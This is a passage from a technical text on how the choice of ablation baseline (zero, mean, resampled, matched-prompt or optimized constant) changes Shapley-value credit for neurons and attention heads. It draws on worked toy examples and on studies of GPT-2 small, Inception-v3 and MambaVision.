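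Zero ablation can miss information that a neuron conveys by outputting zero. Suppose a classifier reads film reviews that are all either "good" or "not good". One neuron outputs 1 if it detects "not" and 0 otherwise, and the model's score for the label "favourable" is 1 minus twice the neuron's output. For the review "good", the neuron outputs 0 and the score is 1. Zero ablation changes nothing, so the neuron gets no credit, even though the model relies on its output to tell the two reviews apart. If the two reviews are equally common, mean ablation replaces the neuron's output with 0.5, which lowers the score to 0 and gives the neuron a credit of 1.

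In this example, zero ablation and mean ablation give the neuron the same average credit over the two reviews. For "not good", the correct score is negative, and zero-ablating the neuron changes the logit difference from 1 to −1, for a credit of 2. The average over both reviews is 1, as it is under mean ablation. However, zero ablation assigns all of the credit to the reviews on which the neuron is active, which matters most when a researcher is explaining a single answer.

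The lemma doesn't extend to games with players in several layers, because removing one neuron can activate another. Let neuron 1 output 1, and let neuron 2, in the next layer, output 1 minus twice neuron 1's output, or 0 if that is negative. Neuron 2 is dead in the intact model. If the model's score is neuron 2's output, then $v$ is 1 when only neuron 2 is present and 0 for the other three coalitions. The Shapley values are −0.5 for neuron 1 and 0.5 for neuron 2, so the dead neuron gets positive credit for output it produces only when neuron 1 is removed.

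Khakzar and colleagues saw dead neurons become active in this way in VGG-16, an image classifier. They designed a pruning procedure to spare dead neurons while trying to preserve the model's output. When only 10% of the neurons remained, about 69% of those had been dead in the original network. They regard the resulting networks as artificial constructs that don't reflect how the model encoded the image.

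They nevertheless defend zero as a baseline for ReLU neurons. If a positive output means that a neuron has detected its feature, then 0 means that the feature is absent, whereas a black pixel may be an important part of an image. This argument is weaker for transformers. The neurons of GPT-2 and BERT use a smoother function that gives slightly negative outputs for many inputs, so zero is not their resting value. An attention head has no off state either, since its attention weights always sum to 1. According to Penzai's documentation, many heads commonly attend to the start token, which the tool treats as their default behaviour. Huang points out that a head never outputs exactly zero during training, so part of any measured effect may be the model's response to an unfamiliar input.

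### The case for zero

Unlike mean ablation, zero ablation requires no reference data. Park and colleagues chose zero largely for this reason. Their mathematics prompts differed in length, content and stage of reasoning, so they had no natural set of matching prompts. A fixed baseline also lets researchers add new prompts without recomputing old results.

Park and colleagues' second reason for using zero ablation is less convincing. In a pilot, the mean ablations they tried did little to distinguish the heads they had linked to reasoning from other heads. But a sharper contrast under zero ablation isn't necessarily more accurate, since it could come from differences in the heads' constant parts. They themselves treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs those heads when the alternative is removing them completely.

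Replacing outputs with zero is suitable when a researcher wants to study complete removal. Deleting a head's weights, including its 64 rows of the output projection, produces a smaller network with the same outputs as the zero-ablated one. Michel and colleagues were interested in the time and memory that such deletions can save. For that purpose, $v(S)$ is the measured performance of a network that someone could build and use. Zero also suits Held and Yang's aim because they intended to switch the harmful heads off.

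Even so, an engineer who deletes a head can keep its average output by adding it to the block's existing bias, which requires no extra computation when the model runs. If the average is the same at every position, the resulting network is as small as the zero-ablated one and produces the same outputs as mean ablation.

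## Replacing outputs with an average or with another input's output

Neuron Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou published in 2020, treats the filters of an image classifier as the players and removes a filter by fixing its output at its average. A filter scans an image for one pattern, such as diagonal stripes, and outputs a grid of numbers showing how strongly each location matches. Ghorbani and Zou compute the average over a set of validation images, which the network did not see in training. They call this replacement "zeroing out", although it is zero only if the average is zero. Fixing the output stops information from passing through the filter, and using the average keeps the mean signal to later layers the same, whereas zeros would shift it.

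"Neuron Shapley: Discovering the Responsible Neurons" used Shapley values to score the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Fixing the ten highest-scoring filters at their means cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and fixing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Fixing 20 random filters didn't change accuracy. This is good evidence that filters with high Shapley values are ones whose variation matters. It doesn't test the choice of baseline, because the scores were also computed by replacing filters' outputs with their means.

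### What an average keeps and removes

Park and colleagues' division of an output shows that mean ablation removes only the part that varies among the reference inputs (those used to compute the average) and leaves the constant part in place.

In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, Bhargav and Gu (2024) trained a three-layer transformer to continue number sequences. They chose mean ablation because they suspected that the heads in the middle layer mostly add a constant. Replacing those heads' outputs with their means over 1,000 samples raised the model's squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002. This supports the claim that the model hardly uses whatever variation there is in the outputs, but not their conclusion that the outputs themselves hardly depend on the input. Testing how much the model relies on the constant would require another baseline.

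With every filter fixed at its mean, an image classifier gives the same answer for every image. Inception-v3 then has almost no accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou also studied a classifier that identifies gender from photographs of faces, with a test set split 40 to 60. With all its filters ablated, such a classifier still scores 40% or 60%, depending on which answer it gives, and the filters get no credit for that accuracy.

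### Which inputs go into the average

In the three-component model, component B outputs the correct answer, $s$, and the model multiplies it by 3. With +1 and −1 equally common, B's average is 0 and its Shapley value under mean ablation is 3. Now let a fraction $q$ of the inputs have the answer +1, both in the reference set and in the set used for scoring. B's average becomes $2q-1$. With B ablated and the rest of the model working, the average logit difference is $3(2q-1)^2 + 2$, compared with 5 for the intact model, so B contributes

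$$5 - \big[3(2q-1)^2 + 2\big] = 12q(1-q)$$

B adds the same amount to every other coalition, so this is also its Shapley value. It is 3 when $q$ is 1/2, 2.25 when $q$ is 3/4, and 0 when every input has the same answer. In the last case B's output is constant, so B is a null player, even though the weights and B's computation have not changed.

The same thing can happen in a language model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that help language models judge whether a statement is true. They paired each statement with a version from the opposite class and placed every replacement value on a scale where 1 is the neuron's original output, −1 is its output on the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither class. If a fraction $q$ of the reference statements belong to the same class as the statement being tested, mean ablation gives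 a value of $2q-1$ on average. It therefore removes the signal when the reference set is balanced, but leaves most of it in place when 90% of the set shares the tested statement's class, because the value then averages 0.8.

In a balanced dataset, the overall mean is guaranteed to match the midpoint between a neuron's outputs on the two statements only on average across pairs. When the two outputs are close together, even a small gap between their midpoint and the overall mean is large relative to the difference between the outputs. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, some mean ablations landed more than five units from the midpoint, far outside the range between the two original outputs.

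Reference sets also differ in breadth. Many studies of GPT-2 small use the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". If a head detects that a sentence has this form, its output barely varies across IOI prompts. Replacing that output with an average over those prompts therefore preserves the signal, and the head gets almost no credit. An average over ordinary web text would remove the signal. Researchers use both kinds of average. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports replacing heads' outputs with their means over natural text, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes its averages over altered versions of the task's prompts.

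Li and Janson compared two reference sets on IOI: the original prompts and the same prompts with random names. They ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers separately and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. The average loss was 0.0405 with the first set and 0.0412 with the second. The close match suggests that the choice of names matters little, but both sets keep the same sentence pattern, so it doesn't show that general text would give similar results.

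### One average or one for each position

A transformer component has an output at every position in the text, so its average can be a single vector for all positions or a separate vector for each. Suppose a head outputs 4 at the first of four positions and 0 at the others, whatever the text. Separate averages reproduce its output exactly, so the head is a null player. A single average replaces the output with 1 at every position, which removes the difference between the first position and the others. If later layers use that difference, the head receives credit for it.

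Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, measured a difference of this kind. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba blocks, which process the patches of an image in sequence and keep a running memory. The step size controls how strongly each patch updates that memory. When Kousar and Zia replaced the step size in all six Mamba blocks of the smallest model with a single average over images and positions, accuracy fell by 0.54 percentage points. When they used a separate average for each position, it fell by only 0.15. Most of the first loss therefore came from erasing a fixed pattern across positions rather than from losing information about the particular image.

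Averaging a component's output separately at each token position can leak information when prompts differ in length. Only the longest prompts reach the last positions, and if just one prompt reaches a position, the average there is that prompt's own output, so ablating the component at that position changes nothing. Li and Janson found this problem in their IOI prompts. They computed means over 20,000 samples, with a separate mean for each early position and one pooled mean for all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onward.

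### Averages that the network never produces

An average can also be a value that the component never outputs. Suppose component D outputs +1 for sentences in the past tense and −1 for sentences in the present tense. The two are equally common, so its average is 0. Component E outputs the correct answer, $s$, which is unrelated to tense, and the model's score is $E \times D^2$. Since $D^2$ is 1 on every input, tense never affects the answer. The table gives the logit difference under mean ablation and when the replacements come from another random input.

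| Components working | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 |
| D, E | 1 | 1 |

Under mean ablation, D and E each have a Shapley value of 0.5. Under resample ablation, D gets 0 and E gets 1. The values differ because mean ablation sets D to 0, which switches off the multiplication in a way no real sentence does, while resample ablation can only give D the value for the wrong tense, which has no effect. Real networks can easily compute functions like this. If one ReLU neuron responds to positive values of D and another responds to negative values, their outputs sum to 1 for every sentence but to 0 when D is at its mean.

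The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* raises this as a general objection to mean ablation. Training shapes how later layers respond to the outputs they receive, but it doesn't directly constrain how they respond to an average outside the usual range. In the appendix's example, a component is irrelevant to a model's numerical predictions, but setting it to its mean happens to push them upward. The ablation therefore seems to do damage on inputs where the model already guesses too high and to help where it guesses too low.

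### Using another input's output

Resample ablation avoids invented values, because every replacement is an output that the network produced on the second input, $x'$. For a present input $x$, the characteristic function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x,x'\sim D}\Big[\,m\big(M_S(x;x'),\,x\big)\Big]$$

where $M_S(x;x')$ is the output on $x$ when every component outside $S$ takes its value from $x'$. The correct answer is still the one for $x$.

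If $x'$ is longer than $x$, Li and Janson use only the first tokens of $x'$, and if $x'$ is shorter, they add padding at its start. The name "resample ablation" is not standard. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, it means taking the output from a paired prompt, which is counterfactual ablation.

Researchers who explain predictions by input features use the same rule, as in the hiring example, where missing attributes came from randomly drawn applicants:

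$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S,\, x'_{N\setminus S})\big]$$

This is the marginal-expectation game, so called because the draw ignores the values of the features that are still present.

The game has a simple solution if the model is linear. Let $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i$, and let $\mu_i$ be the average of feature $i$. Then

$$v(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i\in S}\beta_i x_i + \sum_{i\notin S}\beta_i\mu_i$$

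Adding feature $i$ to a coalition replaces $\beta_i\mu_i$ with $\beta_i x_i$ and changes nothing else. The gain is the same in every coalition, so it is the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

The credit is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its mean. If a model adds $2,000 to the price of a house for every square metre, and houses in the market average 100 square metres, the floor area of a 120-square-metre house gets a credit of $40,000. With a baseline of zero, it would get $240,000.

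The formula also applies to components when the metric is a weighted sum of their outputs. In the three-component model, the logit difference is $3sB + sC$, so B's weight on a given input is $3s$ and its credit is $3s(s - \mu_B)$. Averaged over inputs, this is 3 times the covariance between B's output and the correct answer, which gives the $12q(1-q)$ found above. So a component gets credit only to the extent that its output varies with the correct answer. Most components in a real network don't have a fixed weight, because later layers are nonlinear and compute new outputs from the altered stream.

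### How many draws

With resampling, $v(S)$ is an average over random replacements, so an estimate from a limited number of draws is noisy. If only B is missing from the three-component model, the logit difference is 5 in half the draws and −1 in the other half, a standard deviation of 3. For a single prompt, the typical error is 0.3 after 100 draws. For an average over 1,000 prompts, it is about 0.1 with one fresh draw per prompt. One draw per prompt can therefore be enough to score components over a data set, but explaining a single answer takes many more.

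The noise falls further if the coalitions with and without a component use the same draw. Suppose only A is working and C joins it. With the same second input before and after, C adds either 0 or 4, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. With a new second input each time, the standard deviation rises to 5.8, so the same precision takes more than eight times as many draws.

Mean ablation doesn't add this kind of noise once the average is fixed, but sampling the inputs used to measure $v$ still adds some. For example, Ghorbani and Zou measured accuracy on a new random batch of 128 images for each order of filters.

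### Shared and separate draws

When several components are missing, their replacement outputs can all come from the same other input, or each can come from its own. Suppose two heads, P and Q, both write +1 on one half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the logit difference is $P \times Q$. The intact model's logit difference is then 1 on every input.

| Components working | Shared draw | Separate draws |
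|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 0 |
| P, Q | 1 | 1 |

With a shared draw, the replacements for P and Q agree even though they come from the wrong input, so the fully ablated model performs as well as the intact one. There is no performance difference to divide between the heads, and both have a Shapley value of 0. Separate draws break the agreement and give each head 0.5. They measure the heads' consistency with each other in addition to what the heads convey about the present input, which is all that a shared draw measures.

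*Causal scrubbing* by default takes replacements for unimportant outputs from the same input if they feed into the same later step, and from separate inputs if they feed into different steps. Its appendix gives two reasons for not drawing every output separately: later steps should receive reasonably plausible combinations of values, and the meaning of "every output" would depend on whether the network is written with larger or smaller units. In a Shapley calculation, the researcher fixes the units by listing the players, but the choice between shared and separate inputs still matters. If the players are the two halves of one head's output vector, drawing them separately can produce a vector that the head never writes.

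Drawing all replacement outputs from the same second input also makes the fully ablated network easy to interpret. If the players are all the filters of an image classifier, the empty coalition produces exactly the network's output for the second image, scored against the first image's label. In a transformer, the output only approximates the one for the second prompt, because the first prompt's token embeddings remain in the residual stream.

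### When the mean and resampling agree

The two rules give the same Shapley values, as they do in the three-component model, if they use the same reference inputs and if, for every input and every coalition, the metric is linear in the missing components' outputs (a constant plus a weighted sum of them). With separate draws, the metric need only be linear in each missing component's output when the others are held fixed, so it may multiply the outputs of different missing components. That condition is enough because the average product of independent numbers is the product of their averages. This is why mean ablation also gives P and Q 0.5 each.

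Accuracy and loss fail the condition even in the three-component model. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. With B missing, the two equally likely logit differences are 5 and −1, and the result depends on when the averaging happens.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Score each draw, then average the scores | 50% | 0.66 |
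| Average the predicted probabilities, then score | 100% | 0.46 |
| Average the logit differences, then score | 100% | 0.13 |

Mean ablation also gives the result in the last row. Li and Janson's definition follows the first row and computes the loss before averaging over draws. A paper that reports "resample ablation" without giving the order of these two steps leaves $v$ undefined for these metrics.

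Loss is convex in the logits, so its average over several sets of logits is at least as high as the loss at their average. If the logits were linear in a component's output, resampling that output could never give a lower expected loss than replacing it with its mean. Real networks are not linear, but in Li and Janson's measurements on IOI, ablating one component still gave a higher average loss with resampling (0.0559) than with the mean (0.0405).

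Resampling also makes a larger change to the network. If a component's output has variance $\sigma^2$, replacing it with the mean produces an expected squared change of $\sigma^2$. Replacing it with an independent output produces $2\sigma^2$, because both the old and the new value vary. The typical change is therefore $\sqrt2$, or about 1.4, times as large. Kousar and Zia compared the two rules on the 12 attention and Mamba blocks of the smallest MambaVision model, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and three random draws per block. Resampling did significantly more damage in seven blocks and significantly less in none, but the two rules ranked the blocks almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The study ablated one block at a time, so it doesn't show that Shapley values, which depend mostly on much smaller coalitions, would agree as closely.

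In a linear model, swapping in a component's value from an independent input doubles the expected squared change in the model's output relative to mean ablation, which affects any comparison of the two rules. *Beyond Importance* (2026) scores parts of GPT-2 small by this squared change under each rule and classifies a part as transporting content if the swap score is higher. In a linear model, any component with an effect would meet that test, so a higher swap score is informative only if it is more than twice the mean-ablation score.

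### Pushing the network towards another answer

The main objection to resampling is that it can add misleading information as well as remove useful information. In an example from Li and Janson, a classifier has two possible inputs with different labels and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a reasonable prediction would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or 0.69. If the component instead carries its output from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. Resampling therefore credits the component both for supplying the right information and for not supplying the wrong information.

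Defenders of resampling reply that this is ordinary behaviour for the network. The replacement is an output that the component really produces, and later layers process it as they were trained to, so if the answer changes, they were using the component. *Causal scrubbing* adds that zero and mean ablation can hide such use. Its example is a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches components off during training. The model normally relies on component M2, whose average output is 0, but has learned to use M3 when M2 is off. Setting M2 to 0 therefore does almost no harm and makes M2 look irrelevant, while resampling M2 gives the model misleading information and lowers performance.

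This example is a weaker objection to mean ablation in a Shapley calculation, which also includes coalitions without M3. If either component is enough for the model to succeed, mean ablation gives each half the credit. Under resampling, M2 always outputs something, so M3 never takes over and M2 gets all the credit. Mean ablation therefore shows that the model has a backup, while resampling shows which component it normally uses.

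Resampling one component's output while leaving the others unchanged nearly always creates a combination that the network never encounters, even if each output is normal by itself. This happens because, as Li and Janson observe, a network's components almost completely determine one another. For instance, one can usually recover a neuron's output from the other neurons in its layer.

How much of the damage comes from misleading content varies between networks. Kousar and Zia shuffled the entries of the change that mean ablation makes to a block's output, which preserves the change's size but scrambles its content. In the smallest MambaVision model, the shuffled and real changes did almost the same damage, differing by about 0.02 percentage points of accuracy on average. Kousar and Zia attribute the extra damage from resampling to the larger change it makes. But content clearly mattered in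 DeiT-Small, a standard vision transformer, where the damage from the real and shuffled changes differed by up to 8.75 points in a single layer.

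## Replacing outputs with those from a matched prompt

Resampling changes everything about the input at once, because a random second sentence has different names, a different pattern and often a different length. Counterfactual ablation changes only the information under study. Li and Janson write the matched prompt as $\pi(x)$, where $\pi$ is the rule that produces it from the input $x$. The characteristic function is

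$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,m\big(M_S(x;\pi(x)),\,x\big)\Big]$$

This method differs from resample ablation only in using $\pi(x)$ instead of the independent input $x'$. Changing the rule for choosing $\pi(x)$ changes the game, so MIB, a benchmark for finding the circuit (the group of components) behind a behaviour, fixes each input's matched prompt in advance, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

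### Two prompt pairs

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced the IOI task together with a set of matched prompts. These keep the sentence template and the positions of the names but use three unrelated names, none of which occurs twice. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" becomes "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave the apple to".

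GPT-2 small uses both kinds of information that this change removes. According to Wang and colleagues, some heads detect that "Mary" occurs twice, S-Inhibition heads use that signal to steer attention away from that name, and name mover heads copy the remaining name, "John", to the output.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of all 144 heads with those from such matched prompts, and the average logit difference fell by 3.68. If the heads are the players, the efficiency axiom requires their Shapley values to sum to this amount. The intact model's average was 3.56 in Wang and colleagues' larger sample, so the fully ablated model has little preference between the two names. A matched prompt with Mary as its correct answer could roughly double the total, as reversing both cues did in the three-component model.

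*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) provides the second pair. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two more digits, and any number above 32 is correct. The metric is the total probability of the correct years minus that of the incorrect ones, and the intact model averages 81.7%. The matched prompt changes the last two digits of the first year to 01. On this prompt, a component that normally favours years after 32 favours years after 01, including 31 that are wrong for the original prompt.

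Hanna and colleagues identified a circuit of attention heads and MLP layers for this task. When the circuit ran on the original prompt and the rest of the model ran on the matched one, the metric was 72.7%. When the prompts were swapped, it was −36.6%. A model that spread its probability evenly over all two-digit numbers would average about zero, so the matched prompt must shift probability toward wrong years as well as remove information. One likely reason is that GPT-2 gives less probability to years more than 15 to 20 years after the start year. If it uses 01 as the start year, it will give more probability to years up to about 20, which are wrong for most of the original prompts.

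### Which components a pair can reveal

A useful component normally gets no credit if its output is the same on both prompts, as with component C in the three-component model. In the Greater-Than task, this would apply to a head that only signals that a two-digit number comes next. The backup component in a later example is an exception.

The table shows four changes to an IOI sentence, adapted from Heimersheim and Nanda. The names in the original sentence appear in the order Mary, John, Mary, so the answer is John.

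| Names in the matched prompt | What changes |
|---|---|
| Mary, John … John | The answer and its position |
| John, Mary … John | The answer, but not its position |
| Mary, John … Alice | Whether a name occurs twice |
| Alice, Bob … Carol | All the names, and whether one occurs twice |

The choice of prompt can greatly change how heads rank. Induction heads in GPT-2 small help to detect the repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time. With the three-name prompts, one of these induction heads, L5H5 (layer 5, head 5), ranked second out of 144. With matched prompts that only swapped the two names, all four induction heads ranked outside the top 26. A name still occurs twice after the swap, so much of what these heads detect stays the same.

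The choice of matched prompt matters less when the candidates all remove the same information. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared several matched-prompt designs on ESM-3, a protein language model, in a task that involves detecting repeated sequences. All the designs recovered a shared core mechanism, and the choice of design mainly affected how many components the circuit needed.

### What the replacement still carries

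When the matched prompt has three random names, a head's replacement output contains no information about Mary or John but still contains information about the sentence template. In Li and Janson's terms, the ablation is therefore total for the names and partial for everything else.

This is usually intentional, but the remaining information may help with the task. In the Greater-Than sentences, the noun is the same in both prompts, and Hanna and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may have learned how long wars and dynasties typically last. A head that supplies this information could improve the model's predictions and still get no credit. When the matched prompt swaps the two names, the correct answer can even be inferred from the replacement, because the correct name is always the one that would be wrong for the matched prompt.

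The two prompts share nearly all their tokens at the same positions, so the replacement outputs are less likely to contradict the outputs of the working components. Li and Janson consider this the main reason for the method's popularity. They also point out that someone has to design the pairs for each task, which involves subjective judgment, and that some behaviours may have no suitable pairs. A page of a novel, for instance, has no obvious matched prompt.

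### Dividing one head among its query, key and value

In the query, key and value game from *Circuit Fingerprints*, channels in a coalition $C$ carry activations from the original (clean) prompt, and the others carry activations from the contrasting (corrupted) prompt. The coalition's value $S_C$ measures how strongly the head's own output favours the correct answer, so later layers do not affect it.

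There are eight coalitions, and the Shapley value of the query is

$$\phi_Q = \tfrac13(S_Q - S_\emptyset) + \tfrac16(S_{QK} - S_K) + \tfrac16(S_{QV} - S_V) + \tfrac13(S_{QKV} - S_{KV})$$

Suppose a head attends only to the first two names in the IOI sentence, and the contrasting prompt has the unrelated names Alice and Bob. With clean values, the score is the head's attention to John minus its attention to Mary. With corrupted values, the head copies Alice and Bob, so the score is 0. The head gives John 90% of its attention if the query and keys are both clean, 80% if only the query is clean, 60% if only the keys are clean, and 50% if neither is clean.

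| Clean channels | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| Q | 0 |
| K | 0 |
| V | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Q, K | 0 |
| Q, V | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| K, V | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Q, K, V | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

The query's value is

$$\phi_Q = \tfrac13(0) + \tfrac16(0) + \tfrac16(0.6 - 0) + \tfrac13(0.8 - 0.2) = 0.3$$

The same calculation gives 0.1 for the key and 0.4 for the value channel. The three sum to 0.8, which equals $S_{QKV} - S_\emptyset$, as the efficiency axiom requires.

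Now suppose the contrasting prompt changes only the last name, from Mary to John. In GPT-2, each position depends only on itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values at the first two names stay the same and only the query can differ. If the corrupted query sends 90% of the attention to Mary, the score goes from 0.8 to −0.8, and the query gets credit for the whole change of 1.6. The paper's finding that the query dominates in name mover heads fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which S-Inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries. But for a head that attends only to the first two names, a prompt pair like this one would give the query all the credit whatever the head did with its values.

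### The first and last places in the Shapley average

Researchers seldom measure every coalition of components. They more often use activation patching, which replaces the output of one component at a time. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt but gives one component its output from the corrupted prompt, while denoising runs it on the corrupted prompt and gives one component its clean output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient.

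In terms of the game, the two effects on component $i$ are

$$\text{noising: } v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\}) \qquad\qquad \text{denoising: } v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$$

Noising gives the component's marginal contribution when it joins last, and denoising gives its contribution when it joins first. Each has a weight of $1/n$ in the Shapley value for $n$ players, so with 144 heads as players, the two together have only 1.4% of the weight.

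*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network that computes $a + b - ab$. The paper divides credit among paths through the network, but the two inputs can also be the players. Let both inputs be 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted. If both are corrupted, restoring either one raises the output from 0 to 1, so its denoising effect is 1. If both are clean, corrupting either one leaves the output at 1, so its noising effect is 0. Each input's Shapley value is the average of these two effects, 0.5.

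With two components, the Shapley value is the mean of the denoising and noising effects. This also holds with more components if no joint effect involves more than two of them. A component's denoising effect leaves out its joint effect with another component, its noising effect includes all of it, and its Shapley value includes half. The rule can fail when a joint effect involves three or more components. If three components must all work to produce an output of 1, each has a denoising effect of 0 and a noising effect of 1, but a Shapley value of 1/3 rather than the mean of 1/2.

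Groups of three heads matter on IOI. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, tested all 16,384 subsets of GPT-2 small's 14 most influential heads on 2,048 prompt pairs. They transferred a subset's outputs from one prompt to the other and recorded how often the answer changed to match. No single head or pair passed their threshold for success, but a set of three did. In five other models with the same architecture, two heads were enough.

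Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much noising and denoising results differ. They define the interaction as a head's noising effect minus its denoising effect. With three unrelated names in the matched prompt, the name mover head L9H9 had a denoising effect of 2.575 and a noising effect of 0.294. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.509. It was 0.513 for Greater-Than and 0.919 for IOI prompts that only swapped the names.

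They also prove that the interaction is zero if the later layers respond linearly to the changes, and that its maximum size shrinks as the two prompts' internal outputs become more alike. A closely matched pair therefore tends to give similar rankings in both directions, but reveals fewer kinds of component.

Denoising misses the heads that detect the repeated name. Restoring one of them in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave the apple to" has almost no effect, probably because the prompt doesn't contain "John" for a name mover to copy.

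### Pinned and recomputed components

The two formulas above use the same $v$, but in practice noising and denoising often define different games. To measure the value of a coalition $S$ by noising, a researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and overwrites every component outside $S$ with its stored corrupted output, while the components in $S$ recompute from their inputs. In denoising, she runs the model on the corrupted prompt and overwrites the components in $S$ with their stored clean outputs, while the others recompute. A recomputed component receives a mixture of clean and corrupted inputs, so its output may differ from both stored outputs.

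The two procedures are sure to agree if two conditions hold:

- The researcher pins every player, which means fixing its output at the stored clean value if it is in $S$ and at the stored corrupted value if it isn't.
- Every route from the input to the output passes through at least one player.

Under these conditions, the pinned outputs determine the model's output, so the starting prompt makes no difference. The query, key and value game satisfies both conditions because the three channels carry everything that enters the head.

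Suppose a model has a primary component P and a backup B, which both read a cue that is 1 in the clean prompt and 0 in the corrupted one. P outputs the cue. B outputs the cue if P's output is 0, and otherwise outputs 0. The logit difference is the sum of their outputs. In the clean run, P outputs 1 and B outputs 0. In the corrupted run, both output 0.

| Components in $S$ | Start clean, recompute $S$ | Start corrupted, recompute the rest | Pin both |
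|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P, B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The difference comes from the coalition that contains only B. When the run starts from the clean prompt, P is inactive and the cue is still present, so B becomes active in P's place. When the run starts from the corrupted prompt, B has its stored clean output, which is 0. The Shapley values are 0.5 each in the first game, and 1 for P and 0 for B in the other two. B has a nonzero value in the first game, even though its output is 0 on both complete prompts, because its output changes when the inputs are mixed.

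The second condition also affects the score. If P is the only player and B always recomputes, ablating P gives a score of 1 when the run starts from the clean prompt, because the clean cue still reaches the output through B, and 0 when it starts from the corrupted prompt.

In a transformer, the residual stream carries the token embeddings past every head and MLP layer. At the final position this usually doesn't matter, because both prompts end with the same token, which is why Hanna and colleagues leave the embeddings out of their search. So if all the heads and MLP layers are players and the researcher fixes all their outputs, the two directions agree.

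But pinning every component's output also prevents components from affecting one another. Each gets credit only for what it writes directly to the final residual stream, so a head that works by changing a later head's query gets almost no credit. When Wang and colleagues tested only direct effects on the logits, blocking routes through other heads, a few heads in the final layers stood out. They then found the S-Inhibition heads by testing which heads affected the name movers' queries. To include these indirect effects in Shapley values, a researcher has to let components recompute their outputs and should report which prompt the run started from.

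*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) shows how much pinning can matter in a real model. GPT-2 small has backup name mover heads, some of which take over when the primary ones fail. With ordinary noising on IOI, the backups had an effect of 0.74 on the logit difference and the primaries only 0.14. The researchers then pinned various sets of downstream components at their clean values, so that these could not compensate, and averaged the results. The primaries' effect rose to 1.16, and the backups' fell to 0.60.

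The primaries' low score under ordinary noising matches the small example, where removing P has no effect because B takes over. Unlike B, the backups have a substantial effect even when other components are pinned, so they seem to help in the intact model too. Their lead under ordinary noising may also depend on the prompt pair, which replaced only the second mention of the repeated name. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* changed all the names, and noising then ranked the four backups that most resemble name movers between 15th and 128th, behind L9H9 at 12th.

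Pinning gave a more plausible ranking of name movers, but that doesn't make it the better choice in general. *Slaying the Hydra* also used pinning in an automated search for circuits, scoring each circuit on how well it worked alone, how much damage its removal caused, and how specific that damage was to the task. Pinning all the eligible components lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it improved the specificity score but lowered the other two.

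## Replacing outputs with a constant chosen by optimization

Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024, searches for the constant that reduces the network's performance least when it replaces a component's output. A researcher can ablate with zeros or a mean without checking how those values affect performance.

### The question behind optimal ablation

Li and Janson first ask how well a model could have performed a task, at best, without a given component. They measure performance by how close the model's predictions stay to those of the intact model. The loss on each input is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the ablated and intact models give every possible next token the same probability, and grows as their probabilities move apart. The ablation may change only the component's output, and it must be total, so the replacement can't depend on the input.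 If two total ablations do different amounts of damage, the component's absence can't explain the difference, so Li and Janson use the one that does the least damage.

Let $M(x)$ be the intact network's prediction and $M_i(x,a)$ its prediction when component $i$ outputs the constant $a$. The optimal constant is

$$a_i^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[L\big(M_i(x,a),\,M(x)\big)\Big]$$

The expected loss at $a_i^*$ is called the loss gap, since the intact model's loss against itself is zero.

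In the earlier model with a score of $E \times D^2$, component D marks a sentence's tense with +1 or −1. Mean ablation sets D to 0, which damages the model's predictions. Optimal ablation sets D to 1 or −1, which leaves every prediction unchanged. The loss gap is therefore 0, as it should be if tense never affects the answer.

Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if the loss is the squared distance between the outputs of the original and ablated models, and the model's output is linear in the component's output, with coefficients independent of the component.

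### Finding the constant

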